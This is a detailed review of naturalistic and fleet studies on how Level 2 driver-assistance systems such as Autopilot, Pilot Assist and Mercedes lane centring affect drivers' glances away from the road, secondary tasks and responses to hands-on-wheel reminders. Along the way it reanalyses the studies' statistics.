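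With the assistance on, the 17 drivers spent a smaller share of the time looking at the road centre, but their looks at the road were longer, according to a summary in *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022). Both can happen when looks away from the road lengthen by a larger proportion than looks at it. For example, a driver who looks at the road for 4 seconds and away for 0.8 spends 83% of the time looking at the road. If those times rise to 4.4 and 1.1 seconds, the share falls to 80%.

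In their follow-up paper, Morando and colleagues kept only the stretches in which drivers repeatedly looked back and forth between the road and elsewhere, with at least three glances away and no more than 3 seconds on the road between them. The assistance made almost no difference in these stretches. The median glance away lasted 0.83 seconds in manual driving and 0.85 seconds with the assistance on, and drivers spent about half the time looking at the road in both conditions.

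This is good evidence that drivers who are already busy with something look back and forth in much the same way with or without assistance. It doesn't show how often they get busy. For example, drivers might look away 50% of the time while busy and 15% of the time otherwise. They would then look away for 18.5% of the drive if they were busy for a tenth of it, and 22% if they were busy for a fifth, even though their glances while busy hadn't changed.

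Two other features of the study may have hidden an effect. Only two of the 16 drivers appeared in both conditions, so the study mostly compared different people. If the Volvos' lane keeping aid acted only near the edge of the lane, as many do, drivers still had to steer.

Of the studies here, the Dutch one is the best designed to isolate the system's effect. Stapel and colleagues gave drivers new to automation a car for three months, with the automation off for the first month and available to use as they liked for the next two. Everyone therefore provided a baseline of manual driving before any habits with the automation could form. The team could recover the automation's status for only ten of the 20 drivers, three in Teslas and seven in BMWs.

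The cameras could not reliably show where those drivers were looking. The researchers tried to infer it from head position, but their program was right only 69% of the time, so they measured the amount of side-to-side head movement instead. On highways, it was no different with the automation on than in the first month of manual driving. Drivers can glance without moving their heads, so this is weak evidence against a shift.

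Stapel and colleagues found that drivers moved their heads more when the automation was available but they chose to steer than in the month when it was unavailable. They suggest that people may take the wheel when the situation calls for attention. If so, "available but off", the comparison in all the Virginia work, differs from ordinary manual driving. It would contain more looks at mirrors and side roads, and so make the shift in total off-road time seem smaller than it is.

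### The studies side by side

| Study | Drivers and cars | Time looking away, system off → on | Long looks away, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaspar and Carney | 10 commuters, Tesla, one week | 26% overall | Longer single looks and clusters |
| Shutko and colleagues | 16 Tesla owners, three days | Compared only with radio tuning | Much more variable than radio tuning |
| Dunn and colleagues, owners | 30 owners, several makes, about a year | 13% → 20% | 0.2% → 4.4% over 2 s |
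| Noble and colleagues | 19 owners, same fleet | Higher with system on | Longer looks |
| Anderson and colleagues | 12 Tesla owners, same fleet, roads with junctions | 15% → 23% | Longest in 30 s: 1.1 s → 1.8 s |
| Russell and colleagues | 120 newcomers, five makes, four weeks | No difference | No difference in duration |
| Dunn and colleagues, newcomers | Same 120 people | 18% → 17% | 3.3% → 3.4% over 2 s |
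| Klauer and colleagues | Four datasets | Tasks more frequent; glances not reported | – |
| Safe-D | 47 vehicles | No sizeable differences in behaviour | – |
| Morando and colleagues, all driving | 17 drivers, Volvos | Higher with system on | – |
| Morando and colleagues, busy bouts | 16 drivers, Volvos | About 50% in both | About 4% → 5% over 2 s |
| Stapel and colleagues | 10 newcomers, Tesla and BMW, three months | Head movement only: no difference | – |

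Some rows in the table share drivers or cars, so there are fewer independent results than rows. Three rows come from one group of owners in Virginia, two from the same 120 newcomers, and two from the same Swedish Volvos. Klauer's team may also have reused some of these recordings.

The share of time drivers spend looking off the road varies with the definition of off-road and the choice of clips, but the relative increase among owners is similar in three comparisons. With the system on, the share was 50% higher in the MIT takeover data (36% against 24%), 57% higher among the 30 Virginia owners, and 50% higher among the 12 Tesla owners on roads with junctions. The last two groups overlap, and the MIT figure comes only from the seconds around a takeover, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

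### Can long looks multiply while the average stays put?

Some of these studies suggest that looks away from the road get longer in general, while others suggest more very long looks or a larger off-road share, with little or no change in the typical look. Both descriptions can be true of the same recordings.

Suppose a group of drivers looks away from the road 300 times in manual driving, for an average of 0.90 seconds. Six of those looks (2%) last more than 2 seconds. With the system on, the drivers look away another 300 times. Twelve looks that would have been of ordinary length now last 2.5 seconds, and the other 288 are unchanged. The number of long looks has tripled to 18, but the average has risen only to 0.96 seconds.

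A statistical test could easily miss the change in the average. Looks away typically vary by about half a second around their mean, so the difference between two averages of 300 looks has a standard error of about 0.04 seconds. A rise of 0.06 is about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 2. The rise in long looks from 2% to 6% is about 2.5 standard errors, which passes. A paper on these drivers could correctly report no significant change in mean glance duration and a significant increase in long glances. (Allowing for the fact that looks by the same person are alike would weaken both results.)

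The proportion of long looks also rises if looks become more variable around an unchanged average, which is how Shutko's owners differed from people tuning a radio. On the log-normal curve used earlier, with the radio-tuning mean of 1.02 seconds, a spread of 0.5 puts about 5% of looks over 2 seconds, and a spread of 0.7 puts more than 9% there. In the Swedish bouts, the spread rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52, and the median rose by 0.02 seconds. Together these changes raise the proportion over 2 seconds from 3.9% to 5.0%. Morando and colleagues put the probability of any increase at about 81%, so the evidence suggests an increase but isn't firm.

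The Swedish study found no significant change in the average length of a look away, but its data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.07 seconds to a rise of 0.15 seconds. The top of that range is close to the 0.18-second increase among the Virginia owners.

Drivers can increase their off-road share by looking away more often, even if each glance is no longer than before. If the Virginia owners had kept their glances at 0.77 seconds and changed only how often they took them, their share would have risen from 13% to about 16%, nearly half the increase the researchers recorded.

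More frequent looks also give a driver more chances to take a long one, which can raise the result in any study that reports the longest look in each clip. This effect explains little of the increase in Anderson's Teslas. Going from six looks to seven would lengthen the typical longest look by less than 0.1 seconds, and the actual increase was about 0.7 seconds.

Averages can also differ because of how researchers calculate them. For looks unrelated to driving, Anderson and colleagues give a mean duration of 0.56 seconds with Autopilot off and 0.88 with it on. Dividing their total time by their number of looks gives about 0.87 and 1.18 seconds. Their means are probably lower because they counted clips with no such looks as zeros. The increase is about 0.3 seconds either way, but that is a 57% rise by the first method and 35% by the second.

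None of this explains the results for the 120 newcomers. With the systems on, their proportion of long looks was practically the same as with them off, their average look was slightly shorter, and they looked away no more often. Their results differ from the owners' because the two groups behaved differently or because of how the researchers chose the clips, and using another measure would not remove the difference.

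## What do cars' own cameras show about glances at the touchscreen?

Drivers of Mercedes-Benz test cars took about 20% longer glances at the touchscreen with a Level 2 system on than in manual driving. They were also about twice as likely to take at least one long glance while using the screen. The cars' cameras and software recorded these glances in thousands of episodes. But the data cover only moments when someone was using the screen, and they don't show which episodes involved the same driver.

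### From 322,425 episodes to 10,139

Ebel and colleagues used data collected from Mercedes' internal test fleet between mid-October 2021 and mid-January 2022. Employees drove the cars for testing, transfers and leisure. Ebel, Lingenfelder and Vogelsang (2023) describe the same data collection in more detail in *On the Forces of Driver Distraction*. Most trips were in Germany, and about 90% of the episodes they analysed came from two large saloons, the S-Class and the electric EQS. The touchscreens measured between 11.9 and 17.7 inches.

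The unit of analysis is a sequence, a run of touches with no gap of more than 10 seconds. The drivers had no assigned tasks, so the researchers had to guess where each task ended. If a driver stops for 11 seconds halfway through entering an address, the touches count as two sequences. About a quarter of the sequences are a single touch. The table combines figures from both papers to show how many sequences were left at each stage.

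| Sequences kept | Number |
|---|---|
| All touchscreen use | 322,425 |
| Complete speed, steering and gaze data | 30,158 |
| Driver alone, car moving, no more than 41 touches | 12,142 |
| Same automation level throughout, no long loss of eye tracking | 10,139 |

The first cut mainly removed test-bench runs, cars without the camera and broken data connections, and probably did little to bias the results. The second removed 16,864 sequences because a passenger was in the car and might have touched the screen. The third is a bigger problem because it excludes drivers who switch on steering support halfway through typing an address, and that behaviour would show whether people turn the system on in order to use the screen.

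Of the final 10,139 sequences, 8,655 were in manual driving, 770 were with adaptive cruise control only, and 714 were with both adaptive cruise control and lane centring (Level 2).

### Longer looks, and more maps and lists

Ebel and colleagues fitted two kinds of mixed-effects model. One estimates the mean length of the glances in a sequence, on a logarithmic scale because a few glances are very long. The other estimates the chance that a sequence contains a long glance. Both include a separate baseline for each trip.

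Glances were 12% longer with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 20% longer at Level 2. Based on the model's coefficients, the typical glance lasted about 1.25 seconds in manual driving, 1.39 with adaptive cruise control and 1.51 at Level 2, so Level 2 glances were about 0.26 seconds longer than manual ones. Ebel and colleagues also give a difference of 0.45 seconds. The two figures probably differ because averaging logarithms gives very long glances less weight than an ordinary average does.

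Privacy rules prevented the researchers from identifying drivers, so the models group sequences by trip. The models would treat fifty trips by one employee as unrelated, which overstates how certain the results are. People who like using the screen may also be keener on Level 2 systems. Some of the 20% could then come from differences between drivers, which the researchers couldn't check without knowing who was driving.

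Drivers also used the screen differently at Level 2. The odds that a sequence included the map were 2.3 times as high as in manual driving, and the odds that it included a list, such as suggested destinations, were 1.6 times as high. Use of ordinary buttons did not change. Maps and lists take more looking than buttons, so drivers may have saved them for when the car was doing more of the driving.

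Ebel and colleagues conclude that drivers were more likely to start touchscreen tasks when automation was on. The data don't show this, because every sequence in them includes at least one touch. To measure how often drivers start tasks, a researcher would have to divide the number of sequences by the hours driven at each level of automation. In a doctoral dissertation on this research, Ebel reports that drivers touched the screen more times per sequence during automated driving. A sequence with more touches has more chances to include a map or a list.

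### Odds 3.6 times as high, chance twice as high

The odds that a sequence contained a long glance at the screen were 2.7 times as high with adaptive cruise control as in manual driving, and 3.6 times as high at Level 2. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a chance of 50% is odds of 1 and a chance of 75% is odds of 3. A logistic model, the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes, adds its coefficients on the scale of log-odds. To get back to a chance:

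odds = e^(sum of coefficients), and chance = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

The coefficient for manual driving is −0.94. Adaptive cruise control adds 1.00 to it, and Level 2 adds 1.29.

| | Log-odds | Odds | Chance of a long glance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | −0.94 | 0.39 | 28% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.06 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Level 2 | 0.35 | 1.42 | 59% |

These chances are for a typical trip, one on which the driver's tendency to take long glances was in the middle of the sample. The chance roughly doubles at Level 2, from 28% to 59%, which corresponds to a 3.6-fold rise in the odds.

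For rare events, odds and chances are nearly the same, so the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the chances. For example, on a straight road at low speed, the modeled chance that a sequence includes the map is about 5% in manual driving and 12% at Level 2. That is 2.1 times as high, close to the odds ratio of 2.3.

Ebel and colleagues describe their result as a 263% increase and compare it with the 425% increase in long glances that Morando and colleagues found among Tesla owners. But the 263% is an increase in odds (3.63 − 1 = 2.63), while the 425% is an increase in a proportion. Calculated the same way as the Tesla figure, the increase for the Mercedes drivers is about 109% (from 28% to 59%).

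The two studies also count different things, single glances for the Tesla owners and whole sequences for the Mercedes drivers. If each glance has a chance p of being long, and glances are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in n glances is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Here is what the Tesla figures would look like in sequences of six glances:

| How to count the same glances | System off | System on | Increase |
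|---|---|---|---|
| Share of glances over 2 s | 4.2% | 22% | about 425% |
| Share of sequences with at least one | 23% | 77% | about 240% |
| Odds that a sequence has at least one | 0.29 | 3.44 | about 1,070% |

All three rows describe the same behaviour. The last row uses the same measure as the 263% figure, and on that measure the studies differ by more than Ebel and colleagues suggest. Applied in reverse, the formula converts Ebel and colleagues' 28% and 59% to about 5% and 14% of single glances.

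This conversion is rough because long glances aren't independent and evidently bunch together in certain sequences. *Multitasking while Driving* (2023) used a later, larger dataset from the Mercedes fleet, in which the average sequence had 6.07 glances at the screen, 1.32 of them long. If the long glances were spread at random, about 77% of sequences would contain one, but the chance that a sequence contained one on a typical manual trip was about 44%.

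Longer sequences could also explain part of the rise. If 5.3% of glances were long at every automation level, going from six glances to eight would raise the chance of at least one long glance from 28% to 36%. Reaching 59% would take about sixteen glances, so longer sequences probably don't explain the whole rise.

### Speed and curves

In manual driving, people took shorter glances at the screen when driving was harder. On straight roads, their glances were about 7% shorter at 50 to 100 km/h than at lower speeds, and about 10% shorter above 100 km/h (62 mph). At low speed, their glances were about 5% shorter in curves than on straight roads. The second model of long glances includes speed and curvature, and adding up its coefficients gives the chance of at least one long glance in each situation.

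| Road and speed | Manual driving | Adaptive cruise control | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, up to 50 km/h | 37% | 48% | 61% |
| Straight, 50–100 km/h | 29% | 58% | 65% |
| Straight, over 100 km/h | 25% | 54% | 52% |
| Curved, up to 50 km/h | 27% | 48% | 37% |
| Curved, 50–100 km/h | 17% | 27% | 43% |
| Curved, over 100 km/h | 9% | 26% | 65% |

In the last row, drivers steering by hand through a fast curve almost never took a long look at the screen. With adaptive cruise control, where the driver still has to steer, the chance was fairly low. With lane centring on (Level 2), it was 65%, as high as anywhere in the table. On straight roads there was no significant difference between adaptive cruise control and Level 2. One would expect this pattern if drivers judge how long they can look away by how soon the car would leave its lane.

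The size of the jump is much less certain than its direction. Some of these situations include only 30 to 50 sequences, and none of the differences in slow curves is significant. A sequence counts as "curved" if the steering wheel turned more than 50 degrees at any point or averaged more than 5 degrees from straight, so the slow curves probably include many turns at junctions.

Drivers who take shorter glances at higher speeds may not spend less time looking at the screen overall. In *On the Forces of Driver Distraction*, a program predicted whether a sequence would contain a long glance and how long the driver would look at the screen in total. Higher speed lowered the predicted chance of a long glance but raised the predicted total. Drivers going fast may split the same task into more glances, each shorter.

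The program also separates what drivers touched from how the car was being driven. It was right about long glances 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Long glances were more likely when drivers touched the screen more often, made touches further apart or used lists more, and less likely when they used the fixed bar at the bottom of the screen. After accounting for these factors, adaptive cruise control and steering support each still raised the predicted chance of a long glance. So the longer glances don't seem to come only from drivers choosing more demanding tasks when the car is steering.

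### Is it the steering, or the quiet road?

Glances were 12% longer with adaptive cruise control on, which is hard to explain by steering assistance alone because adaptive cruise control doesn't keep the car in its lane. Dunn and colleagues found no clear effect of adaptive cruise control alone among owners in Virginia. The Mercedes drivers may have used adaptive cruise control on calm roads, where they would have looked at the screen for longer anyway. The researchers couldn't check this because the fleet data include speed and steering angle but not traffic, weather or video of the road.

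If calm roads explained all of the 12%, and people used both systems in the same conditions, steering support would lengthen glances by only about 8% (1.20 ÷ 1.12, calculated from less rounded figures). This calculation is pessimistic because not having to manage the gap ahead may itself free some attention.

The 2023 follow-up strengthens the case that steering assistance is linked to longer glances. It covers 31,378 sequences from 10,402 trips over a year. Glances were 11–12% longer with adaptive cruise control, as before, but 36% longer at Level 2. The odds of a long glance were 1.6 times as high with adaptive cruise control, down from 2.7 in the earlier study, and 3.6 times as high at Level 2, the same as before. Adaptive cruise control no longer had a significant effect on the use of maps and lists.

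The Level 2 coefficient is 1.29 in both papers, but the same odds ratio corresponds to different changes in behaviour because the baselines differ. In the follow-up, the baseline is −0.25, so the chance of a long glance rises from about 44% to 74%, a factor of 1.7, whereas it doubled in the first paper. The researchers warn against comparing the absolute numbers in the two papers, and software updates changed the cars during the year. The follow-up isn't an independent check because it uses the same company's test fleet. MBition, a Mercedes-Benz software company, funded the follow-up, and the data are not public.

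Even so, the results don't fit well with those from the Swedish Volvos, where busy drivers' glances were almost the same length with assistance on as with it off. The Mercedes evidence is stronger on this point because the cars centred themselves in the lane, there were far more of them, and the touches show that the driver was using the screen.

### A simulated driver who minds the lane

*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) offers an explanation of why glances would lengthen. Its simulated driver has one program that drives, one that searches the screen and a supervisor that directs the eyes. While the eyes are on the screen, the driving program estimates where the car is, and the estimate becomes less certain over time. The supervisor returns the eyes to the road once the expected loss from this uncertainty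 outweighs the benefit of continuing the search. With lane centring on, the expected loss grows more slowly, so the glance lasts longer.

They tuned the model on people in a driving simulator and then, without further tuning, compared its predictions with 27,676 sequences from the Mercedes fleet, recorded between February 2022 and February 2023. The model correctly predicted that glances would be shorter at higher speeds and longer with lane centring on. The fit was very close (R² = 0.97), but it was based on only six averages, covering three speed ranges with lane centring on and off. The model also exaggerated the effect of lane centring, predicting glances slightly too long with it on and too short with it off.

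"Optimal" here means only that the simulated driver best balances keeping the car on the road against finishing the search. The model does not cover spotting hazards or keeping a distance from the car ahead. A real driver who behaved this way would be well adapted to a system that holds its lane but poorly prepared for a stopped lorry that the system has missed.

### Other fleets

Employees are unusual drivers. Those in the Mercedes fleet knew the cars well and had extra training for a licence to drive prototypes. Their experience might make them better at timing their glances, or more relaxed about looking away. Data from customers' cars would show how other drivers compare, and more cars now have suitable sensors. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, EU rules required driver monitoring in newly approved models from July 2024 and in all newly registered cars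 two years later. But some of these systems infer attention only from steering, so they would not record glances.

Data from a car's own monitor can also be linked to individual drivers and cover more than the touchscreen. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) followed 27 drivers aged 21 to 75 for 14 months, over 354,768 miles with a Level 2 system on. That is about three times the Autopilot mileage in MIT's 2019 analysis. The drivers were highly responsive to attention reminders. But the monitor issues a reminder only when it detects that the driver is looking away, so a record of reminders leaves out the times it failed to detect this.

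## Do drivers look away more as the weeks pass, and do steering-wheel reminders help?

Drivers new to a Level 2 system usually do more secondary tasks as they get used to the car, but in one trial this happened whether the system was on or off. In a month-long trial of Autopilot, drivers set off 26% more first-stage attention reminders per mile in the fourth week than in the first, but let 64% fewer escalate into louder ones. The reminders clearly affected what drivers did with their hands, but there is little sign that they made drivers watch the road more.

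### Ten drivers in a Volvo

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that expects drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers treated using a phone or other electronics by hand, and taking both hands off the wheel, as signs of inattention, which the paper calls "disengagement". The longer people drove with Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to do these things. With adaptive cruise control alone, they did them about as often as in manual driving, or less.

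Neither sign measures where drivers look, because a driver can hold a phone while watching the road or stare at the touchscreen with both hands on the wheel. Most tasks that occupy the hands also draw the eyes away, so an increase in those tasks probably means drivers looked away more. The trial can't show how much more, or how long each look lasted.

*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), originally reported that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. It also reported that they were more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. IIHS later found mistakes in the video labelling, had all the Volvo S90 footage relabelled, and raised the figures to more than 3 times and 17 times.

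The correction describes both new figures as comparisons with the start of the trial, but the 17 is more likely a comparison with manual driving, as the 12 was. In later data for the same group, the odds of having both hands off the wheel in the last two weeks were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, and 9.6 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

### Two more groups, one of them distracted from the start

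*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with the original ten drivers (group A) and two new groups of ten (B) and nine (C). The full figures are in a preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024). Analysts labelled what drivers were doing on limited-access highways above 25 mph. As well as using a phone or the car's controls, this time they counted eating, grooming and reaching for objects as visual-manual tasks. The odds ratios in the table compare Pilot Assist with manual driving, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

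| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-manual tasks, odds ratio, weeks 1–2 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 2.25* |
| Visual-manual tasks, odds ratio, weeks 3–4 | 1.21 | 3.32* | 1.34 |
| Both hands off, odds ratio, weeks 1–2 | 3.78* | too rare | 11.3* |
| Both hands off, odds ratio, weeks 3–4 | 17.4* | too rare | 8.44* |
| Time on visual-manual tasks, Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 → 3–4 | 5.7% → 18.8% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% |
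| Time on visual-manual tasks, manual driving, weeks 1–2 → 3–4 | 12.1% → 16.8% | 12.8% → 9.6% | 15.2% → 18.7% |

At first, groups A and B were cautious with Pilot Assist and did fewer other tasks while using it than when they were steering themselves. By the second half of the month they did more while using it, slightly more in group A and clearly more in group B, as one would expect if trust grows with use. Group C spent nearly a third of its Pilot Assist time on visual-manual tasks from the beginning.

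The changes in groups A and B are based on very little driving. Group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in the last two weeks. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, which is less than four minutes, or about 20 episodes of 11 seconds each. Group B used it for about 36 minutes and spent nearly nine of them on visual-manual tasks, mostly eating, grooming and similar activities. These episodes averaged 22 seconds with a standard deviation of 59, so a few long ones, possibly from one driver, could account for much of the increase.

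Over the whole month, only group C spent a larger share of its driving time on visual-manual tasks with Pilot Assist than without it. When each half of the month is weighted by the hours driven, the shares with and without Pilot Assist are about 32% and 17% for group C, 11% and 14% for group A, and 11% and 12% for group B. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups did these tasks more often with Pilot Assist, but for groups A and B that is true only of the second half of the month.

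Group C's cars had different software. An update in June 2017, before group B began, kept the steering active where it used to drop out, such as in tunnels, on curves and at exits without lane lines. Another in July 2018, before group C began, strengthened the hands-on-wheel warning with an icon that turned from amber to red and repeating tones. More dependable steering might encourage drivers to look away, but a stronger warning should discourage it.

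But group C also had different training. Researchers stressed the system's limitations to groups A and B. With group C they stressed its benefits, and a researcher demonstrated it on the road before the volunteer took over. Researchers also recruited group C from people who drove at least 100 highway miles a week while commuting, and this group drove more than twice as many hours as either of the others. Because the software, the training and the drivers' habits all changed together, the result can't be attributed to any one of them. In the published version, Reagan and colleagues suggest that people who drive a lot on highways, where the system works well, may adapt to it sooner, which is plausible but can't be tested with this trial.

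The high figure for group C probably overstates how much those drivers looked away, because the researchers counted holding a phone as a visual-manual task. Group C drivers held a phone for 9.0% of all their driving, compared with 1.9% in group A and 0.8% in group B. They spent only 0.5% of the time manipulating it, for example by typing. The group had only nine drivers, so one or two who habitually drive with a phone in one hand could raise the total considerably.

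Some of the change over a month may have nothing to do with automated steering. In *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2022) followed ten people for four weeks with a system that controlled only speed and following distance. The odds of inattention, measured by the same two signs as in the 2021 paper, rose more with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving. But the odds of manipulating a phone or driving hands-free rose only in manual driving. Perhaps people relax as they get used to a borrowed car.

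### One day a week without automation

To separate the effect of the system from the effect of getting used to the car, researchers need to see the same people driving manually when they would otherwise have used the system. For *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) lent 30 newcomers to such systems a Tesla, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac for six to eight weeks of commuting around Salt Lake City. The drivers had to leave the automation off on one randomly chosen day each week. The team compared that day with another from the same week, in similar weather, when drivers could use the system as they liked. Coders labelled the drivers' behaviour without knowing whether the system was on, because the dashboard icons were taped over.

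The full report on the project, by Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, gives the averages:

| Share of driving time | System on | Driver chose to steer | No-automation day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-manual tasks | 11.9% | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| Texting | 4.7% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Signs of fatigue | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

The system looks harmful when compared with the times drivers chose to steer, with significant differences in texting and fatigue, but no difference in the table is significant when the comparison is with the no-automation day. The most likely reason the two comparisons differ is that demanding roads led drivers both to take over and to put their phones down. Drivers used the system 73% of the time in good conditions, but only 61% when they faced at least two difficulties, such as heavy traffic and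 roadworks.

Even the no-automation day is not a perfect match, because it includes busy stretches where people would have steered themselves even with the system available, so whole days are easier to compare. On the days when drivers were free to use the system, it was on for about 77% of the labelled time. Combining the first two columns in that proportion gives about 11.2% of the time on visual-manual tasks, compared with 10.9% on the no-automation day. For texting, the figures are about 4.3% and 3.8%. This rough calculation suggests that having the system available added little to the time drivers spent on these tasks in a day, and that they mostly shifted the tasks to when the car was steering, which may be a better time for them.

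This is the strongest evidence against the view that Level 2 systems make people more distracted, but the trial measured tasks rather than glances. A difference that isn't statistically significant among 30 people may still be real. The drivers also knew that someone would watch the video of their no-automation days.

Drivers did more visual-manual tasks as the weeks passed in every condition. The share of time they spent on these tasks rose from 5% in week 1 to about 14% in week 8, and Cooper and colleagues found no sign that it rose faster with the system on. Drivers texted for 0.4% of the time in the first week and between 3% and about 5% afterwards. Much of the increase may therefore have come from drivers behaving more carefully during their first week in a new car with cameras, rather than from gradual learning.

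Warnings from the systems also became more frequent, which Cooper and colleagues interpreted as a sign that drivers were monitoring in a more relaxed way. The trend was significant but uneven, with warnings averaging 0.21 a minute in week 1, peaking at 0.37 in week 5 and falling to 0.20 in week 7. Only 12 drivers were left by week 8. Coders were told to count a Tesla's text message and its flashing light as two warnings, so the rates are a poor basis for comparing makes.

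Other parts of the project give some support to the idea that drivers grow complacent. Researchers rode along on test drives before and after the weeks of commuting. Behavioural tests suggested that, on the simpler of two highways, drivers using the system paid less attention to driving the second time. Recordings of brain activity showed no such decline. In questionnaires, drivers said they had become more comfortable letting their minds wander.

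### From a silent icon to a lockout

Unlike these trials, the Model 3 trial by Mueller and colleagues shows how drivers respond to a reminder, because the researchers labelled drivers' eyes, hands and secondary tasks around each one. The 14 newcomers drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot in a month and set off 3,858 reminders, or one every 3.2 miles (about every three minutes at 65 mph).

If the driver doesn't satisfy the torque sensor, the reminders escalate:

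| Stage | On the central display | Sound | Duration or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey hands on a wheel, a message to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light | None | Up to about 15 seconds |
| 2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | Up to about 10 seconds |
| 3 | The same, with the light flashing faster still | Two short tones | Leads quickly to stage 4 |
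| 4 | Large red hands and a message that Autosteer is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | The car slows down and locks the driver out of Autosteer |

The sequence varies. In three cases the car went straight from the first stage to the fourth, and the first stage sometimes lasted less than a second before escalating. Escalated sequences took 18 seconds on average, and the longest took 38. At a steady 65 mph, a car covers about two thirds of a mile in 38 seconds.

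About 98% of the reminders ended at the first stage, after an average of three seconds. Drivers usually stopped them with actions that don't require looking at the road. In two thirds of all cases they nudged the wheel, including 126 times with a knee or another part of the body. In 14% they rolled one of the small scroll wheels on the steering wheel, which Autopilot accepts as proof of attention.

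Drivers also get reminders when they are holding the wheel as Tesla asks. In 52% of the first-stage clips in which the hands were visible, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was holding it too still for the sensor to detect. A reminder is therefore poor evidence that the driver was inattentive, or even that their hands were off the wheel.

### More first reminders, fewer escalations

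The rates in the table are per 1,000 miles on Autopilot, which allows for the fact that some weeks included more driving than others.

| Week | First-stage reminders only | Escalated reminders | Lockouts (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

First-stage reminders rose by 26% from the first week to the fourth, with nearly all the increase coming by the third week. Escalated reminders fell by 64%, but the size of the fall is uncertain (95% confidence interval 23% to 83%) because there were only 72 escalated sequences in all. The share of reminders that went beyond the first stage fell from 4.6% in the first week to 0.8% in the fourth.

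First-stage reminders got shorter, from an estimated 3.5 seconds in week 1 to 3.1 in week 4. Mueller and colleagues write in the abstract of their published paper that people learned to respond more quickly. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both weeks. They may have become better at getting the sensor to detect their hands, for example by learning how hard to turn the wheel, without reacting any sooner.

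In 37% of the clips, drivers took both hands off the wheel within ten seconds of the end of a reminder, and they did so about 1.1 seconds sooner in week 4 than in week 1. In the clips around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. Drivers already had a hand on the wheel when 80% of the reminders began at the start of the trial, compared with 43% by the end.

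### Where the eyes went

Around first-stage reminders, drivers appeared to pay less attention to the road in week 4 than in week 1. The share of time they spent looking off the road was 9 percentage points higher, as was the share they spent on tasks unrelated to driving.

However, Mueller and colleagues count looks at the Tesla's display separately, and these fell by 8 points over the same period. The two changes almost cancel out, so the share of time drivers spent looking at the road, mirrors and windows differed by only a point or two between week 1 and week 4. If the display counted as off-road, as the centre stack does in MIT's earlier Autopilot papers, the off-road share would hardly have changed.

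Drivers changed where they looked when they weren't watching the road. Newcomers have good reason to study the display, but less once they know the car. It matters if they then spent that time looking at a phone in their lap, because a lap is further from the road than the screen and nothing there helps with driving. But that would not mean they watched the road less. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of getting used to Autopilot from those of getting used to a Model 3.

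Within each episode, the reminder itself drew the eyes away from the road:

| Around first-stage reminders | 10 s before | During | 10 s after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at road, mirrors or windows | 77% | 56% | 74% |
| Looking down or over the shoulder | 11% | 12% | 9% |
| No hands on the wheel | 48% | 40% | 35% |
| Doing a task unrelated to driving | 26% | not given | 23% |

Drivers looked at the display 12% of the time before the reminder and 32% of the time during it, because they had to look there to read the message. The share of time they spent looking at the road fell by 21 percentage points over three seconds, a small loss of about 0.6 seconds per reminder.

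The last column shows that in the ten seconds after a reminder, drivers had their hands on the wheel more than before it but looked at the road slightly less, 74% of the time compared with 77%.

Escalated reminders followed more serious inattention. Drivers looked at the road 62% of the time before these reminders and 50% afterwards. They were doing something unrelated to driving 49% of the time before and 47% afterwards, so their attention did not clearly recover even with the tones. None of these changes is statistically significant, because drivers' eyes were visible in only 30 of the 72 clips.

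All of this glance data comes from the seconds around reminders. The first-stage clips with usable glance data total about 16 hours, while 12,161 miles at 65 mph would take about 187 hours. The trial therefore shows where drivers looked for at most about 9% of their time on Autopilot. The clips are also unusual, since each includes a moment when the sensor detected no force on the wheel. Because drivers took their hands off more as the weeks passed, the week 4 clips contain much more hands-free driving than the week 1 clips. The off-road share could therefore have risen by more or less in the clips than over whole trips.

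### Sixteen lockouts, twelve of them one driver's

Four of the 14 drivers ignored the reminders long enough for the car to slow down and lock them out of Autosteer. This happened 12 times to one driver, twice to another, and once to each of the other two. Mueller and colleagues had expected few lockouts, if any.

Lockouts, the harshest measure in the sequence, fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. One driver accounted for three quarters of them, so the fall mostly reflects a change in that driver's behavior. The lockouts may have caused that change, but it might also have happened without them if the driver had grown tired of the noise.

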